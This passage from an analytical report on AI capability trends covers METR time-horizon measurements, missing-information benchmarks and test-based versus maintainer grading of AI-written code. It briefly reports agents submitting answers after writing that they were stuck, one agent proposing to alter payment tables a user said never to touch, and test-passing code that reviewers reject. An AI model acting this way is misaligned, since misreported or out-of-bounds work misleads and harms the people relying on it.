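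They also warn against extending the straight part of the curve. METR's January suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and the curve could turn flat or steep again beyond that point. The one-week horizons of late 2026 are beyond it.

### Errors in the fitting and in the human times

A model's measured time horizon also depends on other choices in the analysis. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR tried about ten other ways of turning success rates into a horizon. In one experiment, it changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's success rate, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it dropped to 50% at a longer task length.

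METR (2026) acknowledges, in a note on the limitations of time horizons, that doing better on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. This is a known weakness of describing a model's whole record with two numbers. Across the alternatives in the March note, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons err in the other direction, overstating current capability about tenfold. Tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, and Moss argues that the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Nguyen and Fithian's model allows for this variation, yet its success curves for the strongest AI models nearly match the ordinary ones, so a tenfold error looks unlikely for those AI models. Moss also treats the error as a shift in level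 that moves forecasts by at most about a year.

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Changing the tasks often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, partly because tasks of one length may happen to be messier than tasks of another, or cover different subjects. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over seven. A handful of machine-learning research problems caused nearly all of the change. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at machine-learning research problems.

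Individual human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of baseliners' times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, since some are that long only because someone happened to be slow. But METR ignores failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. On the longest tasks, baseliners often failed more than half the time. Measured the same way as an AI model, METR's baseliners had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low, because the payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up and moving on.

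In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler estimated how these uncertainties affect the trend. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10%. This is good evidence that ordinary noise in the human times did not create the trend.

One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Witkin suspects instead that the recorded times for long tasks are too long. Data on who attempted which task would help decide between these possibilities, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for it. These checks vary only the treatment of METR's tasks, so a doubling time can be very robust on software tasks and still be wrong for a different kind of work, such as a job in billing.

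### Outside software

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the measure to existing benchmarks from other fields. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, doubling every two to six months. On computer use, where an agent operates a web browser or a desktop with a mouse, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. If horizons double every four months, this gap equals about two years of progress. Misplaced clicks explain at least part of it. They were involved in more than 75% of a sample of failures on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks.

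Tesla's self-driving system improved far more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR calculated this from the average distance drivers reported covering before they had to take over, converted to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. Driving has several features of messy work, since other people act unpredictably and a mistake can be irreversible. It was also the only case in the comparison based on records of real use rather than a benchmark. However, one company's system is weak evidence of a difference in trends. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but could not get the data to measure it.

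In some fields a horizon made no sense. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline would give it a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is almost meaningless as a measure of its ability. A question about a long video may need no more steps than a question about a short one, and the length of a video is a poor guide to how long a person needs. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether o1 could do it. METR requires the odds of failure to rise by at least 28% when a task's length doubles before it uses the measure. In its own suite they rise by about 80%.

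A critic of the METR chart argued in a reply on the website of the AI newsletter Transformer that the benchmarks do not confirm one another, because annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. The objection is largely right. One METR researcher estimated the times for the MATH benchmark by attempting 28 problems himself, and he solved 24. METR largely agrees about realism. It expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in its field and does not know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. The comparison across benchmarks is better evidence that time horizons differ enormously between kinds of work than that they all grow at the same rate.

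### Longer computer work and everyday job tasks

The XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests computer use on longer and messier tasks than the original OSWorld. Its 108 workflows take people a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original tasks. In one workflow, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old company website. It must find the right amount among confusing receipts, recover an employee detail from an earlier report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. A simulated user answers the agent's questions using a limited set of facts.

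Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, completed 20.6% of the workflows and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. Completion fell towards zero on the longest workflows. But tasks that people found easy were often still hard for agents, so the researchers conclude that progress measured by time horizons carries over only partially to such workflows. The agents failed mostly by dropping stated constraints, missing messages, guessing when they should have asked, and submitting work without checking it, and rarely because of trouble with clicking or coding.

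Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes. A curve through that score and the 20.6% at 1.6 hours crosses 50% at around 16 minutes, which gives a rough estimate of the model's horizon on computer tasks. METR had estimated the earlier Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours, over 40 times longer. The gap between software and computer use was therefore about as wide in 2026 as METR had found a year earlier. The 16-minute estimate is weak because it relies on only two benchmarks, and the newer one is messier by design. Some of the fall from 83.5% to 20.6% comes from that messiness, so the horizon on tidy computer tasks is probably longer than 16 minutes.

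Results differ on everyday job tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) built more than 6,000 text tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of the models' work. On tasks that take people about 1.5 hours, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

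Mertens and colleagues contrast two ways automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, AI suddenly becomes able to do a narrow set of tasks. In a rising tide, it improves gradually on many tasks at once. If success fell steeply with task length, AI would go from failing nearly all tasks of a given length to completing nearly all of them soon after its time horizon reached that length, as in a crashing wave. The study found mostly a rising tide, and Nguyen and Fithian describe its link between human time and AI success as weak.

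When task length only weakly predicts whether AI succeeds, even the doubling time of the time horizon becomes unreliable. A rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% multiplies the odds of success by about 1.56. If the odds fell with task length as steeply as they do in METR's suite, that rise would mean the horizon doubles about every 20 months. If the odds fell by only about a tenth with each doubling of task length, the same rise would mean the horizon doubles about every three months. The success rate is more useful here. Mertens and colleagues project that it will reach 88% to 97% on most text tasks by 2030 if recent trends continue.

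The results also suggest that work from real occupations is not always harder for AI than METR's tasks. In mid-2024, a 60% success rate on 1.5-hour tasks implies a horizon of more than 1.5 hours, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon on METR's suite was 18 minutes. The standard was lower, though, since the projections refer to work of "minimally sufficient quality". The researchers also chose tasks that a language model can address in text, which leaves out much of what makes the surrounding job messy, such as chasing a colleague for a missing figure or getting two departments to agree.

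## Experiments that take information out of a task

Models do worse on tasks that METR rates as messier, but those tasks may also involve harder subjects or less familiar tools. An experiment can separate these influences by changing only one feature of a task. Researchers take a task with complete instructions and remove an important detail or make it vague. They then compare success rates when the model has the full instructions, has to guess, or can ask a simulated user who knows the answer. When the model has to guess, the success rate falls by anywhere from a few percentage points to nearly its full value, depending mainly on whether the model can work out the detail. Asking recovers only part of the loss, though the newest models are much better at it.

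*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o cut each problem report down to a vague summary and played the user, answering questions only from the full report and some accompanying notes. Models almost never asked anything unless they were pushed to in the instructions. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full information, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The summaries were vaguer than most real reports, because GPT-4o removed code and error messages that even careless users tend to include.

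### A spreadsheet with a missing colour

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) removed details from longer tasks to produce 285 altered versions. Some came from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. In one of its tasks, the agent has to make a formatted copy of a spreadsheet, with header cells in sky blue (#87CEEB) and every value centred. In the altered version, the agent is told to change the header colour but not which colour to use, so an agent that picks yellow fails even though it followed the instructions.

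The table shows how the request changes and how often Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in each condition. A single task has too few runs for a meaningful rate, so the percentages cover all tasks of each kind whose missing detail proved essential in trial runs. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds.

| Condition | What the agent knows about the header | Simulated company (40 altered tasks) | Tool use (50 altered tasks) |
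|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Make it sky blue, #87CEEB | 54% | 100% |
| Must guess | Change its colour | 7% | 14% |
| May ask | Change its colour; a user knows which | 20% | 70% |

The middle row is low by design, because Pu and colleagues called a detail essential only if every trial run without it had failed. Comparing the first and last rows is more informative, because even with a user available who knew the answer, the model solved 30 to 34 percentage points fewer tasks than it did with the full text. Removing a detail did little harm when trial runs had shown that agents could reliably infer it. On 20 tool-use tasks of that kind, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 90% of the time without the detail and 100% with it.

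Replacing a detail with vague words can do more damage than deleting it. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 30% of the simulated-company tasks after details were deleted, but only 19% when vague words replaced the same details. In the spreadsheet task, deletion leaves an instruction to "make sure all cell values are in their cells", which is odd enough to alert a careful reader. The vague phrase "a specific shade of blue" reads naturally, so a reader may guess the shade. The billing manager's request to move "the old records" has the same problem because its wording gives no sign that anything is missing.

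### What real requests leave out

When experimenters choose which details to remove, their results can't show how much less often models succeed on ordinary requests. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) used real requests as its guide. Of 718 opening requests from developers to coding agents, 88% stated the problem and little else, compared with 7% of the problem descriptions in two standard benchmarks. The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark problems to match the real requests, kept the underlying code and tests, and ran seven models on both versions without letting them ask questions.

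All seven did worse, and the average success rate fell from 46.8% to 40.4%. By METR's formula, with the slope of 0.86 used earlier, this is equivalent to shortening the time horizon by about a quarter. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would make up the difference in less than two months. The conversion is rough because the slope comes from different tasks, but it suggests that short, casual requests alone can't explain a large gap between benchmarks and real programming.

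Casual wording had no measurable effect when the information stayed the same. Removing the steps to reproduce a bug, the description of the user's computer and other incidental facts together lowered scores by less than two points. Removing the statement of what the program should have done lowered them by eight. Users rarely include that statement, perhaps because it seems obvious to them. *Saving SWE-Bench*, an earlier benchmark by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also rewrote problems in the style of real users. According to Kim and colleagues, it changed several properties at once and so could not separate these effects.

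The 6.4-point loss could be too high or too low for real use. It may be too high because developers normally correct an agent in later messages, which the experiment did not allow, and because some solutions may have been reasonable answers to the shorter request but failed tests written for the longer one. It may be too low because an agent can often recover a missing fact in a programming problem by reading the code, whereas the billing employee can't find out what the manager meant by reading the database. The study also left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

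### Why asking recovers only part of the loss

An agent that is allowed to ask questions can still fail because it doesn't notice that information is missing, because it notices but continues without asking, or because it asks and uses the answer badly.

An agent that asks no questions may have failed to notice that information is missing, or may have noticed and not asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either a full report or a vague summary and told them to ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the summaries and asked needlessly about 8% of the full reports. Stronger encouragement cut these rates to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, although it was about as good at programming as Claude Sonnet 4. With encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions more than 90% of the time whether it had the full report or the summary, so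 its questions did not show that it had noticed missing information.

Gaps are harder to spot when they appear only partway through the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks, most with three to five gaps each. One task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database, with no indication of how quick a stop has to be. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the written request. It solved 91% of these tasks with full information and 39% when it had to decide what to ask, again counting the best of three runs.

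Missed gaps could account for nearly all of that loss. The database tasks have four gaps on average, and the agent has to resolve every one. If it has an independent 61% chance of finding each gap, it finds all four in 0.61⁴ ≈ 14% of runs. The chance that it finds all four at least once in three runs is about 36%, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. An agent that handles most gaps will therefore still fail most jobs that contain several.

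The models' written reasoning gives some evidence that they notice gaps without asking about them, which is the second failure. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without showing doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised the problem. In 45% of the runs classed as alignment failures, it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

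Pu and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they changed only what the model was told about the user's time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions across 300 runs when its instructions described a user waiting to help, but 124 when they described a busy executive. Asking raised its average partial-credit score by 26 points in the first case and 17 in the second. The tasks were the same, so the model must have been able to identify many of the missing details it didn't ask the executive about. Some restraint is sensible, since interruptions take up people's time, but here it also lowered the model's score.

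Poor use of answers is harder to isolate. When forced to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six per problem, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw Qwen learn from the user which file to change and then search the code for that file anyway. Often the question itself is the problem. Llama 3.1 70B asked one user whether there were any known workarounds and learned only that the user didn't know. Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked what behaviour the user wanted, which a user can be expected to know.

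### Making tasks longer on purpose

Long tasks create failures that resemble missing information even when the instructions are complete. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lengthened tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics, either by inserting required steps, such as a permission check, or by joining several separate tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 handled small additions but failed nearly all tasks beyond a certain length. Web tasks reached that length after very few additions, while database and operating-system tasks reached it after more.

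Multiplying the subtasks' success rates predicts a good part of this decline. An agent that completes one subtask 80% of the time will complete three independent ones 51% of the time and eight 17% of the time. Only a steeper decline would show that agents handle each step worse because the task is long. Joining separate tasks also doesn't create a long task in METR's sense. Wang and colleagues measure length in steps and subtasks, so their breaking points can't be converted into hours of human work.

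The researchers' classification of the failures is more useful here. A language model sorted failed runs into seven kinds, and it agreed well with a human expert on a sample of 40 runs (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Four kinds arise as the agent works and made up 72.5% of the failures: bad plans, misread or unclear instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment, and mistakes that later steps build on. The other 27.5% were false assumptions, information that no longer fitted in the agent's memory, and what the researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in which the agent ignores an instruction that is still in its memory. In one example, a user tells the agent never to touch the payments tables, and much later it proposes deleting an index on them.

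Asking the user doesn't prevent that kind of error, because the agent doesn't realize it needs to ask. According to Wang and colleagues, planning and memory failures dominate as tasks grow longer. Agents on long office projects are therefore likely to lack some facts because no one supplied them and to forget others they were given. The researchers also argue that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix this, but a comparison of two models from 2025 is weak evidence about future ones.

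### Users who answer too well

Simulated users make these experiments cheap and repeatable, but they are unusually helpful. In HiL-Bench, the simulated user immediately gives the exact answer to any question about missing information and replies "irrelevant question" to anything else. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) compared simulated users with 19 real people on planning tasks such as assigning nurses or scheduling drivers. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the real people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user.

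Zhou used the recorded conversations to make the simulated user more realistic and then tested four leading models. Their first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of the tasks when facts were missing, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that would not, so their questions only slightly favored the facts that mattered. The benchmark has only 43 tasks, so the exact figures could shift, but the difference between real and simulated replies is large enough to suggest that the other studies' recovery rates are too high.

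These designs also cover a narrow range of messiness. Pu and colleagues study missing facts and leave out requests with several reasonable readings. HiL-Bench includes ambiguous and contradictory requests, which make up 58% of its gaps, but each has one correct resolution that the user already knows. In an office, the manager may not have decided what counts as an old record, or sales and accounting may give different answers. The agent then has to help people reach a decision, which a benchmark with a stored answer can't test.

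### Rapid gains on one benchmark

Most of these studies test a handful of models from about the same time, so they provide little evidence on whether missing information slows the trend. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page is an exception, and as of early December 2026 it covered several generations of models. When the models had to decide what to ask, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 4% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 40% and GPT-6 Astra solved 65%. Among Anthropic's models, the score rose from 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Claude Fable 5.2. The top model, Muse Wonder 1.0, solved 80%.

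The gap between working with full information and having to ask must also have narrowed. In the April paper, GPT-5.3-Codex solved about 77% of the tasks with full information, and its score was 73 percentage points lower when it had to ask. Even if GPT-6 Astra solved every task with full information, its score would be at most 35 points lower when it had to ask. On this benchmark, missing information seems to lower scores by a shrinking amount, with no sign that it slows the rate of improvement.

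Progress was uneven, and general ability does not fully explain it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.7, and DeepSeek V4 Flash beat the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro by nine points. The benchmark's structure also exaggerates small gains. In the earlier calculation for tasks with four gaps, increasing the chance of finding each gap from 61% to 79% raises the best-of-three score from 36% to 77%.

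Developers may also have trained their models for this kind of test. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, and Trinh and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can teach models to deal with missing information, at least where a program can check whether each question was useful. They rewarded a small model, Qwen3 32B, for useful questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on software tasks.

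## The same work graded by automatic tests and by people

Some experiments keep the task and the model's work the same and change only the grading. A program checks whether the model's code passes a set of tests, and then a person decides whether the same code is good enough to use. In two such experiments on software, METR found that human reviewers accepted far fewer solutions than passed the tests, a difference equivalent to making time horizons roughly three to six times shorter. There is little sign that this gap grows as models improve.

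### Working code that nobody could use yet

The first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), is now mostly of historical interest because it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The model attempted 18 requests for fixes or new features in two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about eight million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each request, with an average of 1.3 hours, and had written tests for their solutions. METR ran these tests on the model's code without showing them to the model.

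The code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed one randomly chosen run for each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 solutions had passed the tests, but the reviewers judged none of them ready to merge into the project's code. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair a solution, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. The table shows how often the reviewers found each kind of fault.

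| Fault | Failed the tests (11 solutions) | Passed the tests (4 solutions) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Every solution had at least three of the five faults. Except in the first row, the faults were about as common in solutions that passed the tests as in those that failed, although four passing solutions are too few to show a moderate difference or to show that usable code was rare. Even if reviewers would accept half of all test-passing solutions, they would reject all four about one time in 16.

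Stricter grading, rather than missing context, may explain some of the gap found in METR's own codebase, where models did roughly 40 points worse than the maintainers' working times predicted. Maintainers had graded that work by hand. On these 18 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, close to the roughly 44% that its time horizon of about an hour predicts at the developers' average time.

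### Maintainers review SWE-bench solutions

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger and better-designed study. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell the reviewers who had written each change. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

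The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% rate would get a corrected score of 50%. The corrected scores were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points.

METR says that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing AI changes even after the correction. The study's averages imply that the reviewers accepted about 37% of them, compared with 68% of the human changes, so the corrected rejection rate is about 45%. But the study had only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected rejection rate between about a third and just over half. METR's published intervals don't include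 this uncertainty.

### What the tests leave out

A software test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected one. In one stdlib-js task, the model had to write a function that cuts text between visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes stays whole. Its function did the same thing as the human version but was longer, checked its inputs unnecessarily and didn't use an existing library function that counts visible characters. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. The reviewer estimated that fixing all of this would take 15 minutes.

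Some poor choices cause trouble only when someone changes the code later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to add a function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to error output. Both currently go to the same place, so a user sees a normal message. If a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, these messages will be split in two. A maintainer would reject the change for this reason, but it would pass a test of what the program prints today.

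Other requirements concern behaviour that the request doesn't mention, such as staying compatible with older code. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers raised during code review into extra tests. Many AI repairs passed the original tests but failed the new ones. Some of the disagreement between tests and reviewers therefore comes from a shortage of good tests. Developers can reduce that part without a human grader if somebody thinks of the requirement beforehand.

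Tests can also miss plain mistakes. METR's maintainers rejected some test-passing changes for not solving the problem or for breaking other code. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), a maintainer of LLVM, a widely used toolkit for building compilers, reviewed every AI repair that had passed its tests. Every model produced invalid repairs that passed, because LLVM's tests usually check for one symptom of a bug and do not define everything the compiler should do. On problems of medium difficulty, six of the ten combinations of model and agent software produced no valid repairs.

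The results were much better for security repairs in *SecProbe* (2026), where an expert judged only eight of 100 test-passing repairs incomplete. The expert assessed whether each repair closed the security hole, a narrower question than whether a maintainer would want the code.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests for one particular solution, so a different but correct solution may fail. That would make the models' test scores too low. METR checked a small sample for such cases and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 problems, so this error does little to offset the others on SWE-bench Verified.

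### From a lower pass rate to a shorter horizon

METR's formula can be used to convert the difference in grading into a difference in time horizons. If human grading divides the odds of success by k for tasks of every length, it divides the horizon by k^(1/β), where β is the slope of the success curve.

In METR's study, about 56% of the AI changes passed the tests, or odds of 1.26 to 1. The maintainers accepted about 21% of all the changes, counting those that failed the tests as rejected, or odds of 0.26 to 1. The odds are therefore 4.8 times lower under human grading. With the slope of 0.86 used earlier, this makes the time horizon about one-sixth as long as it is under the tests. Correcting for how reviewers treated human work raises the acceptance rate to about 32% and the horizon to about one-third of its length under the tests.

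METR also estimated each model's horizon directly, using SWE-bench's estimates of how long the problems take people:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

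The geometric mean of the last column is about 6.4, close to the sixfold estimate above. METR does not mention correcting these horizons for the 68% acceptance rate of human work. The threefold estimate is fairer for comparing models with people if reviewers are equally likely to reject a good change from either.

The horizons in minutes are much weaker evidence than the difference in acceptance rates. They depend on the same rough time estimates that exaggerated the earlier trend on SWE-bench Verified. Several of the maintainer-based horizons are also shorter than the estimated times for nearly all of the problems, so METR had to extend the curves beyond the data.

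### Little evidence of a widening gap

Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the models' test scores rose about 9.6 percentage points a year faster than their corrected acceptance rates (standard error 5.5). METR treats this as weak evidence that models improve more slowly under human grading. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The gap widened on Sphinx and pytest but narrowed on scikit-learn.

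The gap could widen that much because newer models pass the tests more often, even if their working code is no harder to accept. About 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's changes passed the tests, compared with 63 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, out of about 95 each. If maintainers always rejected 45% of test-passing changes, after the correction, the gap would widen from 14 to 30 percentage points. That is about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR observed.

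Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* concludes from the same five models that AI programming ability had not improved for over a year. It compares several ways of predicting one model's acceptance rate from the other four, and assuming no improvement gave a smaller error than METR's upward slope (0.0100 against 0.0129). Five points are too few to support that conclusion. Leaving one out can tilt a line through the other four a lot but moves their average much less, so the comparison favours a flat line even if there is a modest upward trend. GPT-5, which wrote noticeably poorer code than the Anthropic models, was also one of the last two models in the series.

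The kinds of fault changed in a more encouraging way. Claude Opus 4's changes were hardly more likely to be accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were now due only to poor code quality rather than failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. A merge-or-reject decision hides the first gain because a change with one remaining fault counts the same as one that doesn't work.

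### Would a second attempt close the gap?

METR's models had one attempt each and never saw the reviewers' comments. The human-written changes in the study had already been revised after review, as developers' work normally is. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suggests comparing how long people and AI agents take to finish a change, including revisions. The repair times from 2025 give a rough idea of how much work remained. Repairing code that passed the tests took 26 minutes, not counting the time to read and check it. This was about a third of the time the developers had needed to write the whole solution.

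Some rejections could reflect fussy reviewers. To check this, METR also counted a change as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this looser standard, but the models' scores were still about half their test scores after the usual correction. Most of the gap therefore can't come from minor complaints about nearly finished code.

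The corrected gap differed between projects, though, at 43 points for pytest, 23 for Sphinx and 18 for scikit-learn. Pytest and Sphinx had only one reviewer each, so it's unclear whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's. Many companies would also accept code without the documentation and test coverage that a large public library needs.

Better instructions probably help, but they have not been enough so far. In the 2025 study, METR told the agent to test its work and run the project's formatting checks, but about three quarters of its solutions still had formatting or typing errors. FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gives models each project's rules on testing, formatting and style. When it came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with only 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. A solution scores zero if it breaks any requirement the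 maintainer considers essential.

Human approval is also an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 AI-written changes that maintainers had merged to make software faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower on its main workload. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same projects. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote the fix in about 70% of cases, which suggests that agents can often repair their own work once someone finds the problem.

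Reviewers may also be stricter when they know that AI wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes. If they still had doubts, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. METR hid who wrote the code, so rejection rates in ordinary reviews could be higher than in its study.

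### Models from 2026

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* applies both standards to more recent models. Its tasks come from 12 open-source projects, with instructions that read like a message from a colleague. The basic score counts solutions that work, as checked by prewritten tests and by tests that an AI agent adapts to each solution. The stricter "tasteful" score also requires concise code that follows the project's conventions and compares reasonably well with an expert's solution. Two AI models judge the last requirement, using thresholds that Snorkel AI calibrated against human reviewers.

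The table covers four generations of models from two companies. The last column uses the same conversion as before and is only a rough guide.

| Model | Works | Works and meets quality standards | Share of working solutions that meet them | Horizon times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% | 3.7 |
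| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% | 3.0 |

In both families, the newest model's working solutions meet the quality standards much more often than the oldest model's do. This is evidence that quality has improved along with test scores. But the improvement was uneven. From Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, the basic score rose by 18 points and the stricter score by only four. Anyone who looked only at the tests would have greatly overestimated that improvement and entirely missed the one from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5.

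The two AI judges are the main weakness. They may be biased towards the kind of code that AI models write, and Snorkel AI deliberately set low thresholds, so any score above two out of five counts as a pass. The leaderboard also covers only about 95 tasks, so chance could explain some of the differences between closely ranked models. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each succeeded on 33 tasks under the stricter standard, but only 13 tasks were common to all three.

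In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers have more influence over the grading because they write the criteria for tasks from their own projects. The October results put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8%. Cognition does not report how the same solutions would do on ordinary tests alone, so these scores can't isolate the effect of grading. The two leaders scored about 10 points lower than on the previous version of the benchmark, and the other six models scored 19 to 27 points lower. The new version has larger tasks and more essential requirements. Many of these requirements test thoroughness, for example whether a model told about a bug in one part of a program also fixes the same bug in a similar part that the request didn't mention.

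## Tasks that need judgement without quick feedback

The maintainers who reviewed AI-written code for METR knew what the code was supposed to do. In some other work, deciding what would count as a good result is most of the job, and nobody learns for weeks or months whether the decision was right. METR's report of 20 November 2026 included two tasks that depend on this kind of judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ratings on the first task have risen over the past year, but there is too little evidence to compare this progress with the growth in time horizons.

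### The new time-horizon chart

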